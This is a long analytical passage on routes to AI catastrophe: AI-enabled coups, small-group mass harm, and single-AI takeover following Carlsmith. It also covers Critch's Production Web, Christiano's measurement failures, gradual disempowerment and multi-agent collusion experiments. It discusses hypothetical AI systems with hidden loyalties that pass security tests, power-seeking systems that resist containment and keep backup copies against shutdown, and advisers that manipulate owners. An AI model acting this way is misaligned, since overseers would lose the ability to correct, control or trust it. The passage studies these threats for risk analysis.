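A model can establish that certain conditions are enough to produce a result. Armstrong and colleagues show that two teams can reach a 50% chance of disaster without either wanting one, and Bostrom and colleagues show that a group of well-meaning, unbiased people can be very likely to do harm. No further data are needed to conclude that such outcomes can occur without anyone intending harm.

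The percentages depend on assumed values. The race model does not determine $\mu$, and raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the risk for two uninformed teams from 50% to zero. The 1% in the hundred-actor example is arbitrary, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Agreement between several race models also adds little support if they all assume that safety precautions slow development.

The models provide a list of things to find out about actual developers: whether precautions slow them down, whether rivals notice and match one another's restraint, how much of the losses from a disaster the company responsible would bear, and whether different actors would make the same mistakes. Whether rivals match restraint matters most for the distinction between actor-choice and emergent risk. In the two-team race, one team's restraint lowers the chance of disaster by 38 percentage points if the other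 team notices and matches it, but by only 6 if it doesn't.

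## Scenarios decided by one person, group or AI system

Mathematical models represent every actor as a set of numbers. Scenarios also describe who acts, with what tools and in what order. When a scenario is a causal chain, a planner can ask at each link who would have stopped the chain there by choosing differently.

The clearest cases of risk from an actor's choices are a leader using AI to seize control of a state, a small group using it to kill large numbers of people, and a misaligned AI taking power for itself. A race between AI developers makes all three more dangerous because it leaves them less time to check their systems and customers.

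### A coup that needs no soldiers

Anyone who has seized a state by force has needed many helpers. Soldiers have to occupy the broadcasters, police have to make arrests, and officials have to keep paying salaries and supplying electricity, and any of them can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow in August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

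Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, and each will obey with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. All ten obey only 11% of the time. (Real commanders watch one another, so both obedience and refusal can spread.)

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI more broadly capable than people would remove this protection. If machines can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs their cooperation. A very small group, or even one person, could then carry out a coup, including in an established democracy. One version of the chain has five steps:

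1. The armed forces and ministries replace people with AI systems, because the systems are cheaper and faster. A legislature could stop the chain here by keeping people in the posts that matter.
2. The systems come to obey one person ahead of the law. An engineer who refuses to build them that way, or an auditor who finds out, could stop it.
3. That person orders the coup. Their own restraint would be enough to prevent it.
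4. The systems arrest opponents and take over communications. Systems trained to refuse unlawful orders would stop here, as the Alpha unit did.
5. Judges, workers and civil servants protest, but the new ruler doesn't need their work. By now it may be too late for any one of them to make a difference.

The second step can happen openly. A head of government could insist, as part of a general modernisation, that military AI systems follow the leader's instructions without exception. Officials would know about this and could object.

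Someone senior in an AI company could give a model a hidden loyalty by having it trained to behave normally in tests and to serve that person at a critical moment. Davidson and colleagues give the example of military robots that pass their security checks and later carry out a coup. The army that bought the robots would never have agreed to this. The outcome depends mainly on the choices of the insider and of any colleague who notices, and fewer colleagues will be there to notice if AI systems do most of the development.

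A group could also start without controlling the army. If a few people in a company or government have exclusive access to the strongest models, they can use them for weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking while everyone else has only weaker ones. Because they can run many copies of a model, they could do the work of a large intelligence agency without recruiting anyone who might expose them. They could then build up their power until they were able to stage a coup. The choice most useful for preventing this comes early, when a company decides who else can use its best models and who can see what its own executives ask those models to do.

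If copies of one AI model replace all ten commanders, they are likely to obey or refuse together, so an 80% chance of obedience gives the plot an 80% chance of success rather than 11%. If two independently trained models share the posts, the chance is 64%. This is one reason it would help for governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend. However, a single model that reliably refused to take part in a coup would protect the state better than ten officers with doubts, so the risk depends heavily on the developer that trains the model.

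Coups succeed mostly where institutions are already weak, which is the best reason to doubt that the scenario depends on one person. Before a president can command an army of loyal machines, a parliament has to pay for it, generals have to accept it, and courts have to allow it. On this view, the would-be dictator only takes the last step, and a country that allowed all this would have been in danger from the next ambitious leader too.

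The reply is that nobody has to approve the whole chain of decisions. A parliament can vote for automated logistics one year and automated policing a few years later, each for good reasons, without ever voting on whether the state should still need people. Even institutions that work well could fail to detect a hidden loyalty in an AI system. This only partly answers the objection, because a country that tests its systems properly and keeps several suppliers is harder to capture by any route. The leader's character matters most in the year of the coup, but over twenty years and several leaders, the rules for military AI probably matter more.

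### Mass harm by a small group

Plots to cause mass death follow much the same outline whatever the weapon. A few people decide to kill on a large scale but lack the expertise, so they turn to an AI model whose safeguards fail or have been removed. They obtain what they need without making a fatal mistake or being exposed by an informer, then attack before anyone can respond.

The plot ends at the start if the group changes its mind, and a member can end it at any time before the attack by going to the police. A developer can end it partway through by cutting off the group's access, or a supplier can by checking its customers, provided the group can't go elsewhere.

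Most work on such dangers has focused on the tools. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) objects that a tool can do nothing until an agent uses it, and proposes studying the agents as carefully as the tools. A notice from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET, 2016) makes the same argument by analogy: someone with a gun to their head would want to know how powerful the gun is, but also whether the person holding it is angry, unstable or easily provoked.

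Torres imagines one world where everyone is peaceful but many technologies could wipe them out, and another where the population is warlike but only one technology could. Someone who counted only the technologies would rank the first world as more dangerous, although the second is more likely to destroy itself.

Torres asks who would deliberately cause human extinction if everyone on Earth had access to a doomsday button. Anyone who pressed it would have to want everyone else dead and accept their own death. This rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and go on living in it. The remaining candidates are hostile superintelligent systems, individuals with a private grievance, extreme environmentalists and apocalyptic religious groups.

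Even in the last group, Torres found no notable sect that wanted both its own death and everyone else's. The 39 members of Heaven's Gate who killed themselves in 1997 expected to board a spacecraft. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoped to start a world war but believed its followers would survive.

Torres (2023) later emphasised in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* that an attacker's aim can differ from the motive behind it. The paper's typology has four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off a global war, and causing extinction. The typology is useful to planners because the aims require different means. A group that wants a war may need only to provoke states that already have the weapons, so a safeguard designed against an extinction plot could miss it.

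If few people want catastrophe, capability may not be the main limit on attackers, and better tools may add little danger. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on unconventional weapons, gives some support to this objection in George Mason University's *Schar School Scholar Warns of Existential Threats to Humanity by Terrorists* (2023). He notes that most terrorists have constituencies and goals, so they are unlikely to want humanity's annihilation.

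The few groups that wanted to cause existential harm seem to have lacked the means. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) write in *Existential Terrorism* that several violent groups have shown an interest in such harm, but that their ambition has vastly outweighed their capability. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, a Chicago group called RISE planned in the 1970s to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally minded revolutionaries. Aum Shinrikyo's attack killed 12 people, far short of the war its members expected.

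A person needs both motive and capability to cause a catastrophe, so making either more common raises the risk, even when the other is rare. Suppose one person in a hundred million would use a civilisation-ending weapon, and ten thousand people have the skill to make one. If skill and intention are unrelated, the chance that at least one person has both is about one in ten thousand. If AI gives the skill to a hundred million people, the chance rises to about 63%, even though people are no more willing to use such a weapon. Long training may also filter out or reform some dangerous people, and an AI model that made the training unnecessary would remove that filter.

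The invented figures make the danger look closer than Kallenborn and Ackerman judged it in 2023, when they concluded that existential harm from terrorism was extremely unlikely in the near to medium term. A direct attack on humanity would take extraordinary capability. Terrorists with modest means could sabotage protections against another catastrophe or set off a wider breakdown, but only in very unusual circumstances. This judgement would need revising if AI made the required capability much easier to acquire.

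Mistakes may be a greater danger than malice, since far more people could cause a catastrophe by accident than would do so on purpose. In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it accidentally. The chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is over 99%, and studying their motives wouldn't help.

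*The map of agents which may create x risks*, a post on LessWrong, extends this argument to deliberate attacks. It claims that once dangerous technology is widespread enough, only the number of people who have it will matter, not their exact motives. This goes too far, because motives still determine how likely each person is to use the technology. But tracking individual suspects does become hopeless when there are very many of them, as with the thousands of chemists.

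### Takeover by a single AI system

The deciding actor can be a misaligned AI. The best-known step-by-step argument for this danger is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. The report considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for them.

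A system like this could have reason to seek power whatever its objective, because money, computers and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. A power-seeking system would work against the people trying to contain it. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gives each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

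| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over \$1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
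| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the premises, and in May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He didn't publish new figures for the individual premises with the new estimate, but small changes to them are enough to bring the total above 10%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives 12%. Someone who now treats the first premise as certain and changes nothing else gets 7.9%.

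A developer could stop the chain at the fourth premise by declining to deploy a system it can't control. Carlsmith thinks developers would have good reason to do so, because disasters on this scale would be major mistakes for them too. But he expects some to be less careful, and others to feel pressure to follow or be left behind. The second premise is itself a structural cause, so if one developer withholds a system, a rival may soon deploy a similar one.

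After deployment, the people who run and regulate the system still have chances to contain it. A trillion dollars of damage is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but it is far less harm than all of humanity losing power. Carlsmith expects earlier failures to lead to recalls, new laws or even international bans. He notes that nuclear accidents contributed to a decline in nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that societies have largely avoided human cloning. Such corrections could fail if AI abilities grew too fast, or if a system behaved well for years because open defiance wasn't yet worth the risk.

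David Thorstad questions the motive for takeover in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He argues that theorems meant to prove that agents with many different goals would seek power don't establish what the argument for catastrophe needs. Carlsmith's case can survive this criticism because it relies on informal reasoning, not the theorems, but it loses a possible source of proof.

Even if some systems seek power, no single one is likely to gain a decisive lead, meaning enough of an advantage to defeat everyone else together. A system that outperforms every individual worker may still lose to organisations that have well-behaved AI of their own. It would need computers, money and perhaps factories, and others might notice it acquiring them. If several developers are at about the same level, its strongest opponents could be almost as capable.

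One good reply is that if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, their abilities could grow so fast that a lead of a few months becomes a very large advantage. Another is that a person could give an AI system its lead. One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that someone who attempts such a coup has to trust AI with seizing power and can't easily have other people monitor it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself.

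These replies keep the single-system scenario possible, but they don't make it the most likely form of AI takeover. Carlsmith says he is less concerned than some other writers with one actor coming to dominate the world, and his fifth premise covers the combined effect of many systems, so his 5% isn't an estimate of the risk from a lone AI. If a single system were responsible in half of his cases, its share would be about 2.6%. The other half would include cases where correcting any one system would change little, which are emergent risks by the counterfactual test.

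### How much a causal chain can establish

If every step in a scenario is possible and the steps are compatible with one another, then its outcome is possible. Working through a scenario can also reveal safeguards that a list of dangers would miss. For example, few people would have thought that having several suppliers to an army protects against dictatorship before working through how a coup with AI might go.

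It is much harder to get probabilities from a scenario. Each added detail makes the scenario more vivid but less likely, because every detail has to come true. The general outcome may be more likely than the scenario, since it can happen in other ways. Carlsmith warns that multiplying the probabilities of many premises can give too low a result for this reason, and also because people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. For example, someone who had just watched AI systems do a trillion dollars of damage might put the chance of worse to come well above 40%.

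Two people who broadly accept the same chain of premises can still reach similar or very different estimates. Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% when he put his own numbers into Carlsmith's premises, then decided that 4% was more accurate. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He also worries that most of his friends and colleagues are already concerned about AI, and that such specific visions of the future are generally wrong.

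A causal chain with one villain is also a weak basis for the counterfactual test, because its writer has already assumed that nobody else would step in. If the dictator in the story has a change of heart, the coup doesn't happen, but in reality a deputy with the same access codes might carry it out.

### Why one actor's success could last

Dictatorships have usually been vulnerable to the ruler's death, an army that changes sides, a popular revolt, or defeat by another country. A loyal AI workforce would make a dictatorship less vulnerable to most of these. AI systems could monitor the population continuously, a general strike would have little effect on an economy that ran without human workers, and the systems could keep enforcing the ruler's instructions after the ruler died.

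Foreign states would still threaten the new regime, at least while they had comparable AI. Lock-in is therefore much more plausible if the coup takes place in the country with the strongest AI, or if one government comes to rule the world. Torres describes a milder route to the second outcome, in which a benevolent world government forms and a demagogue later takes it over.

A misaligned AI could be even harder to remove. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many backup copies that people could only destroy them all by shutting down the internet or every existing computer. People might decide to share power with the system instead, but he doubts this arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reason to seek more power.

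An attack by a small group is different because the group doesn't have to keep control of anything afterward. If the attack kills everyone, the result is immediately permanent. If many people survive, they can rebuild and hunt for those responsible. Most attacks, however terrible, would therefore not cause lock-in unless they also destroyed the knowledge and institutions needed for recovery.

Lock-in also changes whose choices matter. A legislator, an engineer, an auditor or the leader could each stop a coup before it happens. Afterwards, the ruler could still restore elections, but perhaps nobody else could.

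## Scenarios in which no single choice is decisive

In other scenarios, somebody decides on every step, but if that person refused, somebody else would soon take the same step. No would-be dictator or attacker could therefore end the danger by changing their mind.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch calls such a sequence a robust agent-agnostic process in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). ("Multipolar" means that several actors hold power and none dominates.) His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead without changing where the group ends up.

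Critch points out that it can be easier to talk a whole group out of going somewhere than to talk one member out of it. He thinks the same may be true of AI. Correcting or shutting down one AI system or company might not prevent a catastrophe, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the systems and companies operate.

### The Production Web

In Critch's main story, the Production Web, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing companies turn it into management software, which analyzes a firm's cash flow and internal messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can direct their staff without them. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

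The most automated firms negotiate and deliver faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Builders, utilities, materials suppliers and robot factories eventually form a network that needs nothing from outside firms. Software and robots replace the workers, who leave with generous payments. Banks are too slow for the firms, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need to follow events. The firms are also hard to take to court because they sell plentiful goods at very low prices.

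By the time people agree that the firms are working against human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The firms no longer have any reason to please people. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans die out.

Critch then changes who does what, but humanity dies out in every version. In one variant, coding software replaces engineers before anything replaces managers. In another, some banks automate to stay competitive and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a fast variant, software organisations broker deals in a new digital currency and win people over with free houses and food. Early in the second year, they begin covering the Earth with factories that build more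 factories.

Critch attributes the ending these scenarios share to competitive pressure, which he describes as a control loop. A thermostat is a simple control loop that turns on the heating when a room gets cold, no matter which window is open. In the Production Web, firms that automate any remaining slow human step take business from firms that haven't. One can therefore predict that people will lose control of production, even if one doesn't know whether managers or engineers will lose their jobs first. This is the same mechanism as in the selection models, applied to a whole economy.

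The variants illustrate this idea but can't test it, since Critch wrote them all to end the same way. That outcome is robust to the order in which jobs disappear, but in the variant with stricter governments, it depends on some countries offering looser rules. If the largest economies had agreed on the same rules and enforced them, they might have prevented it.

Critch proposes two kinds of remedy. One is to ensure that all the agents have strong preferences against sidelining or killing people. The other is to reduce competition over production to a tolerable level and give companies more cooperative ways to deal with one another. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary, but admits that more work is needed to determine what level of competition is tolerable in a given industry.

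His shorter story of a "flash war" shows why changing the agents may not be enough. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if it detects an attack. One system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. More reliable detectors would lower the danger, but so would more trust and a way to back down. Putting people between the detector and the weapons might achieve little, because they have orders to retaliate and would be acting on the same false report.

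### Whose interests the firms would serve

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, challenged the Production Web story in the comments on Critch's post. He asked why each company in the story would roughly maximise production if its AI systems were aligned with its shareholders, meaning that they tried to do what the shareholders wanted. He argued that an aligned firm would also automate fully, join the web of trades and produce as efficiently as its rivals, but would do so to have more to give its owners later. He asked at what point such a firm would end up using its resources against its owners' interests.

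He asked the same question about each later stage of the story. If the firms were heading for disaster, an aligned chief executive could explain the situation to the board and ask for help in avoiding it. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned systems would work as hard to secure them as they had worked to build factories. Competition can explain why firms produce and reinvest so much, but not who receives the proceeds. Human traders also face competitive pressure, yet most of what they produce still ends up as things people want.

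Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that boards would trade some of it away. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with the board, which corrects its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may discourage them from trying.

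He also warned against treating "almost perfectly aligned" as perfect. If a system has a 99.99% chance of keeping to its owners' wishes at each of a million steps, and one lapse is fatal, its chance of getting through them all is

$$0.9999^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 4 \times 10^{-44}$$

The calculation assumes that the lapses are independent and that nobody can correct them. If the owners can notice and reverse lapses, they may suffer no lasting harm even after a million steps.

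Christiano disagreed that the system in Critch's reply was only slightly misaligned. To him, keeping a board happy with each decision while moving ever further from what it really wants was a central example of misalignment, as was taking someone's property and refusing to return it on request. He agreed that aligned systems might still bargain badly, but he thought the story's ending required a failure of alignment.

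The two also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people in a competitive economy. Suppose everyone earns the same return and wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved. If the average savings rate is $s$ and one owner saves $s_i$, then by the time the economy has grown by a factor $G$, the owner's share of the world's wealth has changed by a factor of

$$G^{\,s_i/s-1}$$

In Christiano's example, the average saving rate is 99% and one owner saves 95%. He estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. On these simple assumptions it falls by only 31%, which helps his case. But an owner who saved 80% would keep 17% of the original share, and one who saved 50% would keep about 1%. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much of people's income goes to safety and comfort. If it is a few per cent, people can remain influential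 for a very long time, but if it is half, they lose nearly all of their share.

Critch expected the larger advantage to come early, when a culture that cared only about power was spreading inside a country that did not share its values. Rival countries would copy its methods to keep up, and the productive sectors of these countries would cooperate with one another better than the countries did. Christiano asked for a concrete case, questioning why American and Chinese widget makers would cooperate against their own countries when each would earn more by charging for its methods than by sharing them. Critch suggested that automated monopolies might negotiate lower prices for each other if both gained, but this example does not show that such deals would harm the firms' owners.

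Carl Shulman, a co-author of the race model between AI teams, argued that a few governments had enough economic power to force companies to slow down. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over \$40 trillion a year and China over \$14 trillion, in a world economy of about \$130 trillion. Honest AI advisers would tell these governments' leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them too. Shulman thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk, unless AI allowed small firms or countries to match the great powers before anyone could stop them.

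Critch remained more worried. He gave at least a 10% chance to two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about 3% to a takeover by a single power. These are one researcher's judgements from 2021, and he said both estimates had fallen over the previous three years.

Christiano has to assume that AI systems will stay responsive to their owners even when the owners can no longer check most of what the systems do, and that property rights will survive competition between states. Critch has to assume that boards and governments will accept a long series of small losses of control, and that no adviser or agreement will stop the series in time. Another commenter suggested that the dispute may depend on how hard the board's check-ins are. If a small team could check a system in a couple of days, abandoning the checks would be mainly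 a failure of cooperation, and a law could require every company to do them. If checking took nearly as much effort as training the system, better technical methods would matter more.

### Goals that are easy to measure

Christiano had described a gradual catastrophe two years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). His version starts from a failure to align AI with what people intend. The essay's first part, "You get what you measure", contrasts goals that are easy to measure with goals that aren't. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a campaign can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure the result.

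Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through many strategies for whatever scores well. Christiano expects people to use stand-ins for what they value, such as profit instead of service to customers, or reported crime instead of safety. In his scenario, these work for a while, but eventually companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces lower reported crime by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors still own shares, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is having an effect.

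At first, people correct the measures themselves, but the system eventually becomes too complicated for them to understand. They then need AI to correct it, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Many people feel that something has gone wrong, but they are getting richer and can't agree on when the trouble began. A state that tries to slow down falls behind economically and militarily. The scenario in this part of the post doesn't require AI systems to kill anyone, and it would be an existential catastrophe only if the loss of control were permanent.

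Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted several steps in this argument. He argued that a system would need general reasoning over long periods to suppress every survey revealing police failures despite creative opponents. But people should find it easier to teach vague goals to such a capable system, just as they can give a person vague instructions. If the system deceived its makers instead, the danger would be the familiar one of a misaligned agent.

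Ngo also thought Christiano had overestimated the pressure on institutions. Large technology companies hold enormous cash reserves, governments regulate finance and health care heavily, and politicians often ignore even simple measures such as economic growth. An automated economy might be easier to monitor than today's, and the effects of millions of systems with different goals might largely cancel out. Pursuing a bad measure can also backfire, since a company that maximises this year's revenue may go bankrupt before one that plans for steady growth.

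Christiano answered that the AI in his story may understand the world very well and that he hadn't meant narrow systems. Its makers don't understand it, however, so they choose between systems by trial and error. They can select for results they can measure, but it is uncertain whether those systems would also pursue what people want but can't measure. He added that AI could bring enormous benefits and human reasoning could still lose influence relative to machine reasoning. Ngo later said he no longer fully endorsed his critique because it had rested partly on a misreading.

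The correction did not resolve Ngo's question of why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems later. Christiano replied that they might fail because the problem was too hard or because change came too quickly. He thought serious investment might begin only five to ten years before extremely rapid change. He also thought the slow decline might end abruptly if people tried to take back control. His scenario therefore differs less from takeover by misaligned AI than it first appears to.

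### Losing the need for people

The most detailed recent argument for a gradual catastrophe, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), relies less on misaligned AI. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply because their work and cooperation are necessary. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has existed without it.

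In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers have received about 60% of that output for over a century. A shop sells coffee to people who have money, and they have money mostly because they can do useful work. When earlier machines took over narrow tasks, people could move into more complex jobs, but AI could do those jobs as well. Competition would push companies to automate, as in the Production Web, and students and employers would stop investing in skills they expected to become worthless, which would speed up the change.

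Rising wages could be a misleading early sign that workers are safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as automation begins and collapse before it is complete.

States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. According to Kulveit and colleagues, governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing troops. Some states that get most of their revenue from oil can be less responsive to their citizens. If taxes on AI companies replaced taxes on wages, and machines did the policing, many more governments could be in that position. No one would have to plan a coup for this to happen, and elections could continue while politicians increasingly asked AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret them.

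Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas have spread through human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an ideology going without human followers. An early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists made Sydney famous, and their accounts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out the personality in other companies' systems. Sydney is weak evidence that ideas can thrive without human hosts, because it did little harm and spread because people found it interesting.

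People could lose influence without becoming poor, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose the economy grows tenfold while human consumers' share of total spending falls from 70% to 10%. Their spending still rises by 43%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that healthy institutions can correct failing ones, but failing ones can also corrupt healthy ones. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to shape both policy and public attitudes. Even a well-meant correction can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it gains power over what they hear.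 The policy paper *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this spiral starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. But Kulveit and colleagues describe separate incentives to replace people in all three areas, so protecting culture first might not be enough.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and multi-agent. In its example pathway, capable AI comes into widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can't afford to survive. Much of the protection therefore has to come after companies build the systems, through rules on how society uses AI and support for people's basic needs.

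### Whether people could still steer

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people might keep an income through shares, redistribution or a basic income. Christiano's question to Critch applies here too. If people own the AI companies and the AI does what its owners want, the owners can decide what the economy is for. This is a good reply for people who own a lot, provided the state keeps protecting their property. It is weaker for people who live on wages and own little, because their safety would depend on the state redistributing wealth, and therefore on whether voting still worked.

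History gives some reason to think that voting and moral pressure could survive. Ngo argued that the treatment of slaves, women and animals improved much more because of elites' moral concerns and public opinion than because these groups gained bargaining power. Ending the slave trade was expensive for Britain. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. These cases count against the idea that institutions serve people only when the institutions need them, but they do not fully test the argument. Norway still needs its citizens' work and taxes, and the British state needed the people who ended the slave trade.

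The result of the counterfactual test also depends on the actor's size. Gradual disempowerment looks like an emergent risk when the actor is a company, since competitors would replace one that refused to automate. It is less clearly emergent when the actor is the United States or China. If either country restrained its own companies, it might persuade the other to follow, as in the two-team race, and together they could change the conditions for nearly everyone else.

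Shulman argues that honest advisers could also help people avoid losing influence. People could ask aligned AI whether this was happening and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that aligning individual systems isn't enough, because each system can follow its instructions while the combined result moves away from what people want. This is true of systems that consider only their own tasks, but it doesn't explain why an adviser that understood the combined result would fail to mention it. The advice might still come too late, or leaders might ignore it because acting alone would put them at a disadvantage.

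Reliance on advice can be a danger in itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, links what it calls situational disempowerment to the larger scenario of gradual disempowerment. If teams of people and AI produced work that no longer reflected human values but was cheaper or better than people could produce alone, competition would spread that work through the economy, and individual habits would add up to a loss of influence for society. The study treats gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural, so examples from individual conversations can't show that it has begun.

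*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal measure for one person:

$$\text{disempowerment} = V_{\text{alone}} - \mathbb{E}[V_{\text{with advice}}]$$

$V_{\text{alone}}$ is how well the person could have achieved their original goals without an AI adviser. The second term is how well they can expect to achieve those goals after a period of taking advice. Under the model's assumptions, people can achieve less without relying on the adviser as its influence grows, even if their goals stay the same. The model leaves out the possibility that advice changes their goals. It does count the benefits of a benevolent adviser, so taking advice need not leave anyone worse off.

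Another formal paper, *The Veto Variable* (2026), finds a separate route to the same condition. A single AI system that correctly pursued human welfare could also leave people with authority in name only, because a measure of welfare may give little weight to their power to overrule the system. If so, planners would have to protect that power directly as well as relieve competitive pressure. Two arguments lead to the same end state, which is a reason to study it but adds little information about how likely either route is.

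Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks people would resist long before such a scenario ran its course. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues, along with Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. People think about what is happening to their societies, and they form movements, strike, pass laws and fight. Such reactions could slow the process, reverse it or divide the world into regions with very different policies. He expects some of the largest disruptions to come from people's reactions to the prospect of very advanced AI, perhaps before it exists.

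This is a serious gap in the scenarios, but Jedlička somewhat overstates it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and whether institutions would check one another. They argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, and that states could use AI to predict and prevent unrest. Neither Jedlička nor Kulveit and colleagues show whether resistance would succeed. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it could lead to a bad settlement or violent conflict as well as reform.

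*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers one explanation of how resistance might fail even if governments kept acting. In its scenario, governments repeatedly rush to help sectors that are visibly collapsing and largely overlook the slow loss of economic influence. This weakness is plausible, but an imagined future can't show how often governments would make the mistake.

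According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever regaining it. A country could therefore depend heavily on AI and still be able to change course. Kulveit and colleagues argue more convincingly that human influence could decline than that the decline would be irreversible. Their best argument for permanence is that strikes and revolts would lose their force, as they would under a dictator with a loyal AI workforce.

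Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output, the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and the amount those systems spend without supervision. These figures could reveal growing dependence, but not whether people could still undo it. A tax office could test that more directly by switching off its AI systems for a week and checking whether staff still knew how to do the work.

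## Experiments with groups of AI agents

The scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume that a group of AI agents can cause harm that nobody told any of them to cause. Researchers can test this on a small scale by putting language models (AI systems that read and write text) into simulated markets, fisheries and populations. As with the mathematical models, they can rerun the same situation with one agent changed or with different rules for all the agents.

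Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which a multi-agent system can fail:

- Miscoordination, where agents have the same goal but choose actions that don't fit together.
- Conflict, where agents have partly different goals and reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. This includes wars, but also overfishing.
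- Collusion, where agents cooperate although people want them to compete, as in a market.

In an experiment on miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on American driving rules and another on Indian rules. Cars pull over for an ambulance to the right under the American rules and to the left under the Indian ones. Untrained copies failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40. Each trained model was following the rule it had learned, so a driving test in its own country would probably not have revealed the problem.

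Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and predicting one another. But they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because in those cases the agents' own goals work against the outcome people want.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Research on collusion began with much simpler programs than language models. In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had programs compete in a simulated market using Q-learning, a method that tries out prices and keeps updating an estimate of the profit from each. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. In *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion*, Schildknecht (2026) rewrote the original code in another programming language and confirmed the result, with profits 70–90% of the way from the competitive level to a monopolist's. The programs also learned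 to punish a price cut with a short price war before returning to high prices.

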